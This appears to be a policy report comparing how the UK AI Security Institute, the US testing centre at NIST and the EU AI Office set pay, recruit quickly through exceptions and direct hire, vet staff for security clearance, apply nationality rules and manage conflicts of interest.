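The deputy director manages operations staff, so this comparison doesn't show a research manager earning less than the researchers they manage. AISI publishes no figures on how often that happens. But if promotion into senior management means leaving the technical scale, a Level 7 researcher might have to take a pay cut of at least £27,000. The best technical people could then stay out of management, leaving people with less technical knowledge to decide which models to test first and whose work was good.

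The simplest remedy is to let technical managers keep the allowance. AISI can also pay someone for leading research without making them responsible for budgets and personnel, since Levels 6 and 7 share a grade. It may have to accept a pay gap for operations managers. In British hospitals, many managers earn less than the senior doctors whose departments they run, and this works where each side accepts that the other has a different job.

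### How the US centre sets pay

The US centre uses the pay system of NIST, its parent agency. NIST groups the grades of the General Schedule into a few broad bands. Managers can set a recruit's salary anywhere within a band, and later rises depend more on performance than on years of service. Congress let NIST try this system in the 1980s and made it permanent in 1996.

NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), a February advert for the centre, offered $121,785 to $197,200 for a job in either of two pay bands. The lower band, ZP-IV, covers roughly grades 13 and 14 and requires a year's experience equivalent to grade 12. The higher band, ZP-V, corresponds to grade 15, the top of the General Schedule, and requires experience of leading technical teams. NIST can extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition, which suits a tour of duty.

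The upper figure in the advert is a legal limit. Federal law caps General Schedule salaries, including the supplement for expensive areas, at a rate on a separate scale for political appointees. An AI specialist on the normal scale therefore can't earn more than an assistant secretary, even if a company is offering more.

The cap cuts pay most in San Francisco, where many of the candidates live. The base rate for grade 13 in 2026 is $90,925. In the Washington area, a supplement of 33.94% brings this to $121,785, the bottom of the advertised range. In the San Francisco area the supplement is 46.34%, so the same person would start on about $133,060. At the top of grade 15, the San Francisco formula would give a senior researcher about $240,000 a year, but the cap reduces this by about $43,000, to $197,200. Pay there reaches the cap by the third of the grade's ten steps.

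Two other tools help a little. The government can set special rates for hard-to-fill occupations, but the same cap applies, so they are more useful for junior staff. Agencies can also pay a recruitment incentive, normally up to 25% of salary for each year the recruit agrees to stay, for at most four years. The full 25% would add about $33,300 a year for the San Francisco recruit on $133,060, bringing pay to $166,300. A colleague at the cap would get another $49,300, for a total of $246,500. That is just under a separate legal limit of about $253,000 on most federal employees' total annual pay.

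With the full incentive, a senior researcher could earn considerably more than AISI's maximum of about $195,000. The obstacle is the centre's budget, since paying 20 people an incentive of $49,300 each would take almost a tenth of its $10 million appropriation. NIST can exempt a few people from the cap by appointing up to 15 experts outside the usual pay rules, but the centre has to share those places with NIST's other laboratories.

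### How the EU's AI Office sets pay

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so EU staff law fixes its pay. The Commission can employ people there in four main ways:

- Permanent officials enter through EU-wide competitions and are paid by grade.
- Temporary agents use the same grades on contracts of limited length, which makes this the most natural category for a senior specialist.
- Contract agents have a lower scale, and most of those in the Commission's departments can stay for no more than six years.
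- Seconded national experts remain employees of their own governments or institutions, and the Commission pays them a daily allowance.

The Commission recruited the AI Office's first technology specialists as contract agents in 2024. Basic pay for graduate-level contract agents starts at a little over €4,000 a month and roughly doubles by the top of the scale. Staff pay a separate EU tax instead of national income tax, and many who move to Brussels receive an extra 16% of their basic pay, so their take-home pay is higher than might be expected from basic pay alone. Even so, an experienced AI engineer could earn far more at a company, and probably at AISI too.

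EU staff law has no equivalent of AISI's technical talent allowance. To pay a specialist more, the AI Office has to give that person a higher grade or a better category of contract. This protects equal treatment across the EU's institutions, but it ties pay to seniority, and some of the best evaluators are in their twenties.

### What happened with older exemptions

Congress exempted several American bank regulators from the General Schedule in 1989, after hundreds of savings banks collapsed. The Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act let them set their own pay and required them to keep it comparable with one another's. The law did not cover the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market. About a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000, and Congress gave it similar powers in 2002.

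Turnover at the SEC then fell. Higher pay probably helped, but the stock market had crashed in the meantime and the SEC's lawyers had fewer other jobs to move to. The regulators also collect premiums or fees from the industries they supervise, a source of money that AI institutes lack. Permission to pay market salaries would do little for the US centre while its appropriation stayed at $10 million.

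DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, received a narrower exemption in a 1998 defence law. It could appoint a limited number of scientists and engineers from outside government without the usual hiring procedure, set their pay outside the normal grades, and keep them for four years, extendable by two. Congress has since raised the number of posts and made the power permanent, which suggests it was satisfied with the results.

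DARPA's reputation predates its special hiring power, although people who want a similar power for AI institutes often cite the agency's record. Its most famous achievement, the computer network that led to the internet, dates from 1969, almost thirty years before it received the power. DARPA was already bringing in outside experts for a few years at a time and giving them money and freedom to run their own programmes. The power made it easier to continue doing this.

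The UK, too, had a precedent for AISI's technical talent allowance when the institute began hiring. In 2013 it introduced a pivotal role allowance for senior civil servants with scarce expertise or major projects to run. *Government digital profession given licence to offer £45k a year extra* (Trendall, 2022) describes a pilot that opened this allowance to digital specialists and allowed up to £45,000 a year. AISI paid larger sums and made them part of the standard offer for a whole group of staff.

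### Whether it is unfair to other public servants

The median civil servant earned £37,820 in April 2026, according to Markson. A Level 7 researcher's allowance alone is almost twice that. AISI's own Pay and Reward Lead, who works on the researchers' allowances, earns £44,620. This is close to the base salary of a Level 4 researcher, whose total pay before tax is at least £40,000 higher.

One argument for paying specialists more is that the state already does this for skills it can't otherwise get, and would have to pay for them in some other form. If AISI hired the same people through a consultancy, it could well pay more, and they would take their knowledge with them when the contract ended. The sums are also small. Paying the top allowance to 100 researchers would cost about £7 million a year. Unions won't necessarily oppose an institute over specialist pay, since the FDA, a trade union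 for senior and professional civil servants, had pressed for changes to the pay rules, including quicker approval when departments need to recruit or keep specialists.

This answer is convincing when AISI staff are compared with the median civil servant, who does a different job. It is less convincing when they are compared with a cyber-security expert in another department who does similar work and could also earn more in a company, but is limited to the digital framework's allowance. If AISI hires that expert, the government pays more for someone it already employed. Under Cabinet Office guidance, departments should consider whether their pay decisions could reduce this internal competition for skills.

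An institute can strengthen its case for a pay allowance by tying it to particular skills, publishing the criteria, and checking each year whether companies still pay more for those skills. These steps also matter legally, because the department may face equal-pay claims if most recipients are men and most of their colleagues on ordinary pay are women doing work of equal value. It will then need evidence that a shortage of candidates explains the difference.

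## Recruiting quickly under rules for fair and open competition

The researchers AISI wants to hire expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Government hiring usually takes months, and AISI raised the problem in 2024 with the Commission, which regulates civil service appointments. The National Audit Office's *Civil service workforce* (2023) put the average hiring time across UK departments at 100 calendar days. US federal agencies took 101 days in the 2024 fiscal year. The *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* of OPM, the US government's personnel office, set a target of 80 days.

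Other UK figures are lower, though still well over a week. For recruitment that finished between April and June 2024, median hiring times in the 17 main departments ranged from 25 to 69 days for grades below the senior civil service, and from 20 to 70 days for the senior civil service's two lower bands, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2024). A few very slow campaigns can pull an average well above the median. Departments have only recently adopted common measures of hiring time, as Civil Service World's *Purpose, platforms and people* reports, so older figures may not cover the same stages of recruitment.

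The one-week figure is hard to take literally, because most people with a job have to give notice and AISI's own selection process can include four interviews. The Commission doesn't say how long AISI's hires now take. But companies can make an offer within days, even if the new employee can't start at once.

### How the UK makes an exception

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires civil servants to be appointed on merit through open competition. Section 12 lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment from this requirement if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the exemption allows the civil service to join a government employment scheme. AISI relies on the first of these grounds.

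The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten categories of exception appointment, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. Departments can make many of these appointments themselves, but they need the Commission's approval in advance if the appointment will last more than two years, the same person has had another exception within the past 12 months, or the job is at director level ("pay band 2") or above. They also need it for a job at any grade that pays at least a director's minimum salary. The salary rule affects AISI most, because it can pay a software engineer enough that the appointment needs the same approval as a director's.

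The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) therefore had to make a business case. It argued that AISI had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the roles needed AI skills that could not be found elsewhere in government. Both points were easy to defend in 2024. The urgency argument weakens as the institute gets older, because a permanent organisation can predict many of its vacancies and advertise them early.

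The Commission worked with AISI on a pilot of class approvals instead of judging each researcher's case separately. A class approval gives a department permission for a set number of exception appointments before it knows whom it will appoint. AISI can then find a candidate, run its tests and make an offer without the added step of sending the Commission a new case each time.

The approval came with conditions on the type of role and on how AISI recruited for it, including technical and behavioural interviews. AISI had to report regularly on its appointments, and the Commission checked that it met the conditions. The first approval covered only a small number of people. After AISI improved its processes and reporting, the Commission expanded the pilot and raised DSIT's allowance of exceptions. The Commission calls this "earned autonomy" and has since offered class approvals to other organisations.

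As a final safeguard, the Civil Service Commission publishes each month the senior or highly paid exceptions it has approved individually. The January list, *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026), gives each person's name, department, job title, type of exception and length of appointment. Appointments under class approvals appear in a separate list every six months, so the public may not learn of an AISI hire until several months after the person has started.

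### How many people AISI has appointed this way

The Civil Service Commission hasn't published the size of AISI's allowance, but its six-monthly lists give a minimum. *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people at AISI, whose appointments DSIT reported between April and October 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment, several research and software engineers, and the chief information security officer. All 15 had temporary 24-month appointments.

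AISI accounted for 15 of the 33 people on that list. The other 18 were all on secondment, so AISI was the only organisation listed that used a class approval to employ outsiders directly.

AISI made more than 15 exception appointments. The list leaves out people paid below the director-level threshold, anyone whose name the Commission withheld for confidentiality, and appointments outside those months. DSIT made 13 exception appointments in July 2024 and three more in August, mostly at middle grades, according to its freedom of information reply, *Response* (2024). DSIT said that many of its recent exception appointments were technical staff for the institute, but did not give a number.

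Exceptions are uncommon in the civil service as a whole, making up 4,498 appointments, or about 7% of the total, in the year to March 2025 (Civil Service Commission, 2025). The Commission issued only ten class approvals that year.

AISI can ask the Commission to extend an appointment beyond the 24 months. In 2024–25 the Commission received 49 such requests for appointments at this level across all departments. It approved 41 in full and 6 in part, and refused 2. AISI can also make a temporary employee permanent, but the Commission must first approve a fair, merit-based process for assessing them. Alternatively, the employee can apply for a permanent post in open competition.

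### How AISI tests applicants

According to AISI's *Careers* page, applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short written statement. They then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding task, followed by two to four interviews, including one with AISI's leaders. AISI adapts the process to each role and candidate, which makes it easier to test security specialists and machine-learning researchers on their own subjects.

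Candidates for non-technical jobs skip the skills assessments but may have to give a presentation or do a task at home. AISI doesn't require any candidate to answer in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result), which many civil-service interviewers expect. A researcher who has never worked in government is unlikely to know the format, and using it well would show little about whether they could find a flaw in a model's safeguards.

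These tests are a better guide to the work than a CV and an interview alone, but tailoring them means that candidates for the same job may do different tasks, which makes it harder to show that the best candidate got the job. AISI can reduce this problem by giving all applicants for a job the same main task and varying only the later interviews.

The tests also slow hiring down. A candidate who needs an evening for the coding task and a gap between interviews will probably take more than a week to finish. AISI could schedule all the interviews in one or two days, but cutting the technical assessment would be a mistake, because the Commission made assessment a condition of the exceptions.

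Posts filled by exception can still be advertised openly. In January 2024 the institute advertised for research engineers, research scientists and team leaders on the government's jobs website, according to WiredGov. A privacy notice from AISI (2024) shows that people could also apply directly through Greenhouse, a commercial recruitment system. These candidates could avoid the government application form until they had an offer, which they then accepted on the government site. DSIT's recruiters created accounts there for those who had none.

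### Direct hire in the United States

The US centre relies mainly on direct-hire authority, which lets an agency fill jobs quickly when it has a severe shortage of candidates. The centre must still advertise the jobs publicly, but as NIST explains in its notice for a research scientist, it doesn't rate or rank applicants or give preference to military veterans. The official making the choice can pick anyone who meets the minimum qualifications, and can also fill other posts from the same advert.

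The UK and US exceptions relax different parts of the ordinary hiring process. British law lets a department appoint someone without a full open competition, but the Commission required AISI to test its candidates thoroughly. American law requires a public advert but not a formal comparison of applicants. NIST's notice mentions only a review of the résumé and supporting documents. The centre may also interview and test applicants, but avoiding a poor choice depends more on the manager there than at AISI.

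Some ordinary hiring rules still apply. Federal employees who have lost their jobs can get priority over outside applicants by scoring at least 85 in an assessment. Applicants for the research scientist post need a record of peer-reviewed publications, but NIST reads only the first two pages of a résumé. Applicants also receive four optional, unscored essay questions and must certify that they answered without AI help.

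These appointments can last up to four years, but the centre may impose a one-year trial period. When the trial ends, the employee loses the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them is in the public interest. An AI company employee who gives up unvested stock for one of these jobs would take a considerable risk, especially after the centre's changes of leadership in 2026.

Direct hire is separate from the excepted service, a category of federal jobs outside the normal competitive rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) explains that excepted posts can have their own standards for selection and pay. NIST can appoint up to 15 technical experts in this way, which is probably the fastest route for a well-known candidate if a place is free.

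### Borrowing people

An institute can also use people it doesn't employ. In December 2025 NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI specialists to fill in a short form, and offered guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits alongside federal jobs. A guest researcher works with NIST's staff under an agreement but isn't a federal employee. Universities and some non-profits, but not for-profit companies, can also lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970.

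The table compares these routes with direct employment. Neither institute gives a typical time for each route, so the second column shows the most likely cause of delay.

| Route | Likely delay | Who pays | How long it lasts | What the person may not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary exception (UK) | Tests and interviews | AISI | 24 months in the 15 published cases | Become permanent without a merit-based process |
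| Secondment (UK) | The home employer's consent | The home employer, the department or both | Usually up to two years | Use the post to benefit the home employer |
| Direct hire (US) | Permission to fill the vacancy | NIST | Up to four years | Stay after a trial year without written certification |
| Guest researcher (US) | An agreement with NIST | Usually a home institution or a grant | As long as the agreement | Make decisions on the government's behalf |
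| Loan from a university or non-profit (US) | Negotiation with the lender | Either side, or both | Two years, with a possible two more | Take part in decisions that affect the lender's finances |

British departments often use secondments, which accounted for 227 of the 461 exception cases that the Commission considered in 2024–25. The Competition and Markets Authority, for example, borrowed 12 lawyers from law firms for five to eight months each. A loan of that length suits AISI less well than it suits a lawyer joining an existing case, because building a test can take five months and a secondee might leave before anyone has used it.

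Borrowed staff are most useful when an institute briefly needs a rare specialist, such as a virologist to check one set of results. They are a poor choice for staffing a testing team, because their home employer can recall them. The US Senate bill S. 3952 would add research-security rules for temporary fellows from outside the federal government, according to congress.wiki.

### How fast hiring goes wrong

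A manager in a hurry tends to approach people they already know. In AI safety, those people often come from the same few companies and universities, and may share ideas about which risks matter. A team recruited this way could test very well for the dangers its members already worry about but miss others. The Commission's public lists don't record how each person found out about the job, so they can't be used to tell whether AISI has this problem. The Commission does expect departments to explain this in their internal requests for exceptions. AISI could publish the information as totals, without identifying anyone.

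Poor records make such problems hard to find. In 2024 the Commission reviewed exceptions that departments had made on their own authority in July and August. It was largely satisfied, but some departments had no central system for tracking exceptions, and some appointments lacked a good reason for their length. The Commission recommended that departments record why they couldn't hold a competition, how they found the person and who would take over afterwards. When it checked again from December 2025, only about half of all organisations had fully carried out its recommendations.

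The Commission's audit for 2024–25 rated DSIT, AISI's home department, "fair", the second of four grades. The rating covers the whole department and doesn't mention AISI. The serious faults the Commission found across government included highly paid exceptions and extensions that departments had made without its approval. AISI would be at particular risk of these mistakes if it lost track of its temporary staff. It keeps recruitment documents for six years, long enough for an auditor to examine a decision after a 24-month appointment has ended. But the records are split between two recruitment systems, so someone has to make sure they match.

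Temporary appointments also tend to end together. If the 15 AISI appointments on the Commission's list started close to the dates DSIT reported them, eight will end between April and July 2027, one in September and six in October. The appointments of the heads of testing and alignment are among the first to end. AISI may already have arranged extensions, but an institute that waits until the final month to do so could lose several leaders during an important test. Institutes should ask each person about their plans at least six months before the end date, and stagger the appointments when they recruit a large group.

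A hiring freeze can block even the fastest selection process. The Trump administration froze federal hiring in January 2025, and according to OPM's *Hiring Freeze Extension FAQs*, the freeze covered every type of civilian appointment, whatever its length, so a direct-hire post was not exempt just because it was temporary. National-security jobs were exempt, which may have helped the centre. According to FEDmanager's *Federal Hiring Changes*, an order later that year removed the freeze's end date and told each agency to set up a committee of political appointees to approve every vacancy. A manager in an agency with such a committee might wait weeks for permission to advertise a job, even if choosing a candidate took only a few days.

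The administration was hiring again by March 2026, when *After slashing federal jobs, Trump administration ramps up hiring* (The Daily Record, 2026) described a new drive to recruit younger staff. But restarting takes time. The US tax agency had planned to hire about 2,200 people to process the year's tax returns, and only 50 had started by the end of 2025. The testing centre advertised several direct-hire jobs, including one in February for its Frontier Assessment team. By the end of September, that team and the Partnerships team were no longer hiring, according to the centre's staff page on NIST's website (2026). An Associated Press article carried by ABC News reported in November that the centre had also lost staff.

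AISI also had no open technical jobs in late November, shortly before the new budget money could reach it. It had been recruiting for its red team until 30 September, so the lack of vacancies doesn't mean that its exceptions to the recruitment rules had failed. But being allowed to hire quickly helps an institute only if it also has money and permission to hire.

### Whether it is fair

Open competition gives everyone who could do a public job a chance to apply for it. Exceptions can take that chance away, and the people who lose it may never know. This is more serious at AISI because its jobs pay far more than most public posts. Exceptions can also hide favouritism, even if most departments use them properly.

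Suspicion of exceptions grew after the change of government in July 2024. Public interest in several appointments that summer prompted the Commission's review. DSIT's *FOI release* records a request for the paperwork behind a temporary appointment to a director-general post, one of the department's most senior. That job was in digital government, not AI model testing. But AISI's researchers entered the same department under the same section of the Act, so a scandal over someone else's appointment could make it harder to recruit researchers this way.

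Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, answers that it helped AISI "not by lowering standards" but by applying its principles with judgement and flexibility. The selection process supports her on merit, since someone who has passed a coding task and several interviews has probably faced a harder examination than many civil servants appointed in the ordinary way. Her answer is weaker on openness, because a demanding test does not help a good candidate who never heard about the job. Public adverts address that objection better, and AISI has often used them.

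In the senior competitions that commissioners chaired in 2024–25, 74% of the successful candidates were already civil servants, although most of the jobs were open to outsiders. Many of them may have been the best applicants. But ordinary competition is unlikely to find many people who can test a frontier model if it mainly selects people who already know how government works.

By its own figures, the Commission refused only 8 of the 461 exception requests in 2024–25 and approved 421 as submitted. These figures don't show how strict it is, because departments may have brought only strong cases or the Commission may have been lenient. In *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*, Owen (2025) reports that the Commission considered 442 cases between January and November 2025, slightly fewer than the 453 in the same months of 2024. Appointments could still have increased, because a class approval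 covers several people without a new request for each.

AISI could answer most of the fairness objection without hiring more slowly. It could advertise every technical post for at least a few days, keep a standing advert for the skills it always needs, and publish how many people applied and how many of its hires already knew someone on the team. The Commission could add the size of AISI's allowance to its six-monthly list. When AISI can't advertise, such as when it needs one particular person for an urgent test, it could appoint that person for six months and hold an open competition before extending the appointment.

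## Security vetting and nationality rules

AISI can appoint a researcher without a full open competition, but it is not exempt from security vetting. According to AISI's careers page, the requirements vary by role and some roles need no vetting, though recruits to those roles must still pass a baseline check on identity and record. Unusually, AISI can give technical jobs to people from almost any country, so it can employ a foreign researcher long before that person qualifies for a security clearance.

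### The levels of vetting

The UK government classifies its information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. OFFICIAL covers most everyday business, and the other two cover material whose loss would do serious damage. The checks in the table come from the UK government's *National security vetting*, and the residence periods come from AISI. The targets, which apply to 85% of cases, come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). The typical times are rougher and come from two articles by the recruitment site Security Cleared Jobs, *How long does it take to obtain security clearance in the UK?* and *Security Clearances*.

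| Level | What officials check | What it opens | Time | Usual UK residence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline check | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | OFFICIAL information | Typically 5–10 days | No fixed minimum |
| Counter Terrorist Check | Also a security questionnaire, spent convictions, and employer and Security Service (MI5) records | Information of value to terrorists, some guarded sites, work near public figures at risk | Target 25 days, typically 6–8 weeks | 2 years |
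| Security Check | Also credit history | Regular access to SECRET, occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | Target 25 days, typically 6 weeks | 2 years |
| Developed Vetting | Also a full review of finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees | Regular access to TOP SECRET | Target 95 days, up to 9 months | 10 years |

Every civil servant and government contractor needs a baseline check, which the employer is responsible for and which doesn't count as a clearance. Under the UK government's *Baseline Personnel Security Standard* (2024), an employer can take on someone with limited UK residence if it manages the risk.

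In *Expression of Interest*, a notice for technical recruits, AISI states a strong preference for people eligible for the Counter Terrorist Check. This is the vetting level for posts that give access to information of value to terrorists, which would surely include working instructions for making anthrax. AISI may prefer eligible recruits because AI testing could expose them to such information, or simply because the check also allows entry to certain guarded buildings.

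The Security Check also covers credit history, because debt can make a person easier to bribe. Developed Vetting examines a candidate's life in much more detail, including any finances shared with a partner. According to the UK government's *Vetting explained*, officials may ask about anything a candidate keeps private, to find out whether someone could use it against them. They may also ask about relatives and friends who influence the candidate. They also consider whether a civil servant's public posts fit the civil service code, which could matter to a researcher who argues about AI policy online.

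Vetting assessors weigh favourable and unfavourable information against the needs of the role and consider how open the candidate has been, according to the Institute for Government. They don't apply a fixed pass mark. Someone who fails after accepting a provisional offer can't take up the job, but can appeal. Officials can also grant a clearance with restrictions, or review a particular risk after 18 months to two years, according to the UK government's *SC*, a guide for Security Check applicants.

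Waiting times depend heavily on how well the vetting service is performing. In April 2022 it completed only 7% of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days, and in September that year it completed 15% of Counter Terrorist and Security Checks within 25 days. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in *Government Departments* (2025) and again in *Defence* (2026) that the service was meeting its targets. But the government reviews those targets regularly and doesn't publish detailed figures, so outsiders can't tell how long AISI's recruits wait.

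The guide advises applicants not to resign from their current job until they have a decision. A candidate with a three-month notice period could therefore take about four and a half months to start a job that requires a Security Check. DSIT has tried to reduce such delays by advertising for a National Security Vetting Manager to work mainly with AISI. UK government policy also lets a department apply for vetting once it has confirmed a recruit's identity and right to work, while the other baseline checks continue.

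### Which AISI jobs need a clearance

AISI's 2025 advert *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* required a Security Check and willingness to undergo Developed Vetting. Its *Workstream Lead* advert, for people who run research teams, makes continued employment conditional on "earning and maintaining" a Security Check, which suggests that a new team leader can start before being cleared. The director, however, must have the clearance before appointment, according to the institute's June 2026 advert. AISI listed only the baseline and criminal record checks for a more general research scientist post, although the duties included designing experiments on frontier models.

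The level of clearance depends on the secrets a job requires, not on how technical the job is. The Strategic Awareness team, which studies where AI is heading and briefs decision-makers, may need intelligence about other countries' AI programmes even if its researchers never see instructions for a weapon. Someone who measures how well a model writes software probably needs no state secrets.

### The legal basis for hiring foreigners

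UK law bars the civil service from employing "aliens", meaning people who are not British, Irish or Commonwealth citizens or British protected persons, unless an exception applies. The *Aliens' Employment Act 1955* has exceptions for staff who are both recruited and employed abroad, and for many Europeans and some Turkish nationals with earlier rights to live in the UK. It also lets the responsible minister issue a certificate allowing anyone else to be employed.

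A certificate can name one person if no suitably qualified British subject is available or the person has exceptional qualifications or experience. It can also cover a class of jobs if too few suitable British subjects are readily available to fill them. Each certificate expires after five years, but the minister can issue another.

AISI doesn't publish which exception it uses. A certificate is the only one that fits an American employed in London as a civil servant with no earlier right to live in the UK. A certificate for a class of technical jobs would also explain why AISI applies the ordinary nationality rules to everyone else, because it would struggle to claim a national shortage of policy advisers. The government must give Parliament a list of certificates every year, with the number of people employed under them, so it should be possible to check whether AISI uses one. People on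 secondment or consultancy contracts may not need a certificate, because the civil service doesn't employ them.

Some jobs are closed to foreigners even with a certificate. The Cabinet Office's *Annex A*, a guide to the nationality rules, explains that only UK nationals can hold "reserved" posts, which rules out Irish and Commonwealth citizens too. All jobs in MI5, MI6 and GCHQ are reserved. Ministers can also reserve posts elsewhere that involve intelligence or other information that could harm national security, if they think the work requires special allegiance to the Crown. About a quarter of civil-service posts are reserved, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service recruitment*. AISI doesn't state whether it has any reserved posts, but a post that handles intelligence could be one.

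AISI offers visa sponsorship for technical roles on its careers page, but the adverts for research scientists and workstream leads applied the standard nationality rules and ruled out sponsorship. Both adverts seem to have gone through DSIT's ordinary recruitment system. AISI ran the *Expression of Interest* through its own system and encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet the standard rules. A foreign candidate should ask which rules apply to a particular campaign before starting the coding task.

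### A researcher from California

Suppose AISI hires an American researcher who has never lived in the UK. She needs a visa, a nationality exception and the baseline check. She has no British records, which complicates the check, so AISI might ask for evidence from the US, such as a criminal record certificate.

Once she passes, she can see OFFICIAL information. She can start immediately on open research, such as work on alignment or Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running evaluations. She can probably test unreleased models too, because a company's trade secrets are not state secrets, and the government's published rules don't require clearance to see them. But the company may set its own conditions, and AISI doesn't publish its agreements with developers.

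A newcomer to the UK would usually become eligible for a Counter Terrorist Check or a Security Check after two years in the country. A Security Check would take about six more weeks and let her work regularly with SECRET material. If she held one of AISI's listed exception appointments, which last only 24 months, her contract would end just as she became eligible. AISI would have to extend it to get any classified work from her.

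Developed Vetting would usually be possible for a recruit from abroad after ten years of living in the UK. By then, any nationality certificate would have come up for renewal at least once, and reserved posts would still be closed to the recruit unless they had become British. An institute that relies on two-year tours of duty can't keep staff from abroad long enough to prepare them for TOP SECRET work, so it has to recruit people who already meet the residence requirement or borrow them from the security agencies.

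Residence matters because vetting depends on records that British officials can search. The Welsh Parliament's *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020) says a lack of UK residence is not necessarily a bar, but the checks must produce enough information for a decision. Employers set different minimums. For a Security Check, the Department for Business and Trade asks for three of the past five years in the UK, and *Nationality & Security*, from the defence contractor Babcock, asks for five years. AISI's minimum of two years is lower than both.

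Babcock also tells candidates that a business case to the vetting service may make up for a gap in residence, with extra evidence such as foreign criminal record checks. AISI could make such a case for the Californian if it badly needed her, though a complete absence of British records is harder to explain than a year abroad. The residence rule can also favour foreigners over Britons. An Indian citizen who has just finished a four-year doctorate in London may qualify for a Security Check, while a Briton who has spent the past six years in San Francisco may not.

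### Dividing the work

An institute can use staff without clearance only if it keeps state secrets out of most of its work. Open research doesn't need to be kept separate. When the institute tests an unreleased model, it has to protect the company's information, which it can do by giving access only to the people working on that test. Classified work on chemical, biological and cyber threats needs cleared staff, approved computers and help from the security agencies.

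AISI hasn't published how it divides the work on a chemical or biological test between cleared and uncleared staff, but an uncleared engineer could write the software that sends a model thousands of prompts and test it on harmless questions. A cleared specialist, perhaps from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, would write the questions that would reveal what the government is worried about, and mark the answers. The engineer would receive only a score, which is enough to tell whether a change to the software made the attack more effective. Cyber tests may need less separation. AISI published a good deal about the design of Zero Energy, its simulated company network, and the NCSC could review that design without revealing its own secrets to the testers.

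Dividing the work this way slows it down. An engineer who can't see why an answer was wrong takes longer to improve the attack, and in a four-day test everyone may be waiting for the same cleared specialist. A team leader without clearance can't attend classified briefings about which threats matter most, so AISI has good reason to require a Security Check of workstream leads even when most of their team can work without one.

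The separation can also break down gradually. Government policy requires a Security Check for anyone who knows enough to piece together a full picture of a SECRET plan, even if their job involves no SECRET documents. An uncleared researcher who helps with one sensitive test after another could reach that point without anyone noticing. Uncleared staff may also be the first to read a dangerous answer, since nobody knows beforehand what a model will produce.

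### What the US centre requires

Citizenship is the bigger obstacle at the US centre, because direct-hire authority doesn't lift the general rule that competitive federal posts go to citizens and nationals. An American can therefore join AISI more easily than a British researcher can join the US centre. A foreigner might still work with the centre as a guest researcher if NIST agreed.

CAISI's published conditions for its staff are fairly light. NIST's notice for a technical post on the Frontier Assessment team requires applicants to be suitable for federal employment, a judgement about their character and past conduct. They must also pass a drug test, and men born after 1959 must have registered for the military draft. CAISI set the same conditions for a manager of its partnerships with AI companies.

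Neither notice lists a security clearance among these conditions, although the technical post includes work with other teams on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The centre probably requires clearance for particular tasks rather than for every job. It can borrow cleared people from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce if it lacks its own for classified tests.

### The case for stricter vetting

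A hostile government could gain a lot from one person inside an institute. Testers often work with models whose safeguards are reduced or off, as in the Zero Energy test. An employee with access to one could try to use it against a real network, or pass on techniques that defeat other models' safeguards.

The baseline check is unlikely to identify someone recruited by a foreign intelligence service. It doesn't include a search of MI5's records or questions about relatives abroad, and the service would probably choose a recruit who could pass the identity and criminal-record checks. A theft could also end AISI's work with the affected company, because developers share their models voluntarily.

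There are good answers to much of this. Company researchers don't ordinarily need a government clearance to build a model, and they know far more about it than AISI's testers, so a spy would usually learn more at the company. Every extra organisation with access still adds some risk, though. Clearance also doesn't guarantee loyalty. Edward Snowden had a top-level American clearance when he copied the NSA's files in 2013. And if AISI required every tester to have lived in the UK for two years, it would lose many of the people best able to find a model's weaknesses.

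An institute can also limit the damage any one employee could do, whatever their clearance. The baseline standard allows people to see only the information their role requires. AISI's advert for a security-compliance specialist listed duties such as keeping a risk register, managing exceptions to the rules and continuously checking that its controls work, including those for frontier models. The advert is evidence that AISI takes the problem seriously, but not that the controls are effective. Other sensible measures would be to record every prompt, keep the model on the developer's computers, require a second person's approval to switch off safeguards, and end access when the test finishes.

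For open research and most model testing, these controls probably protect better than a clearance, because they also apply to cleared staff who prove untrustworthy. They are weaker against someone who works alone for weeks with a model whose safeguards are off, since AISI may discover the misuse in the logs only after the harm is done. AISI should require at least a Counter Terrorist Check for that access, because it is the lowest level of vetting that includes a search of MI5's records. The researcher from California couldn't get one for two years, but she could still run the tests alongside a colleague who had one.

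## Conflicts of interest and staff turnover

The people best able to find a model's weaknesses have often worked for the company that built it, and they may still own shares in it or hope to return. Jade Leung was governance lead at OpenAI before she became AISI's chief technology officer in 2023, as Civil Service World's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* reports. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, also came from the industry. An institute that refused to hire people from AI companies would lose much of its expertise, so it has to control what these recruits own, which tests they work on, and what they do after they leave.

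### Declaring interests

UK civil servants declare their outside interests to their department. The government's guidance, *Declaration and management of outside interests*, treats the appearance of a conflict as a conflict and says that people may have one without realising it. A researcher could easily overlook a small stake in a venture fund, or a partner's job at a start-up that sells to OpenAI.

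The US centre requires its manager of partnerships with AI companies to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after, according to a CAISI job notice. The manager could deal with those companies for a month before an ethics official sees the form. Filers name their investments but don't have to give the value, so the official has to ask how much a holding is worth.

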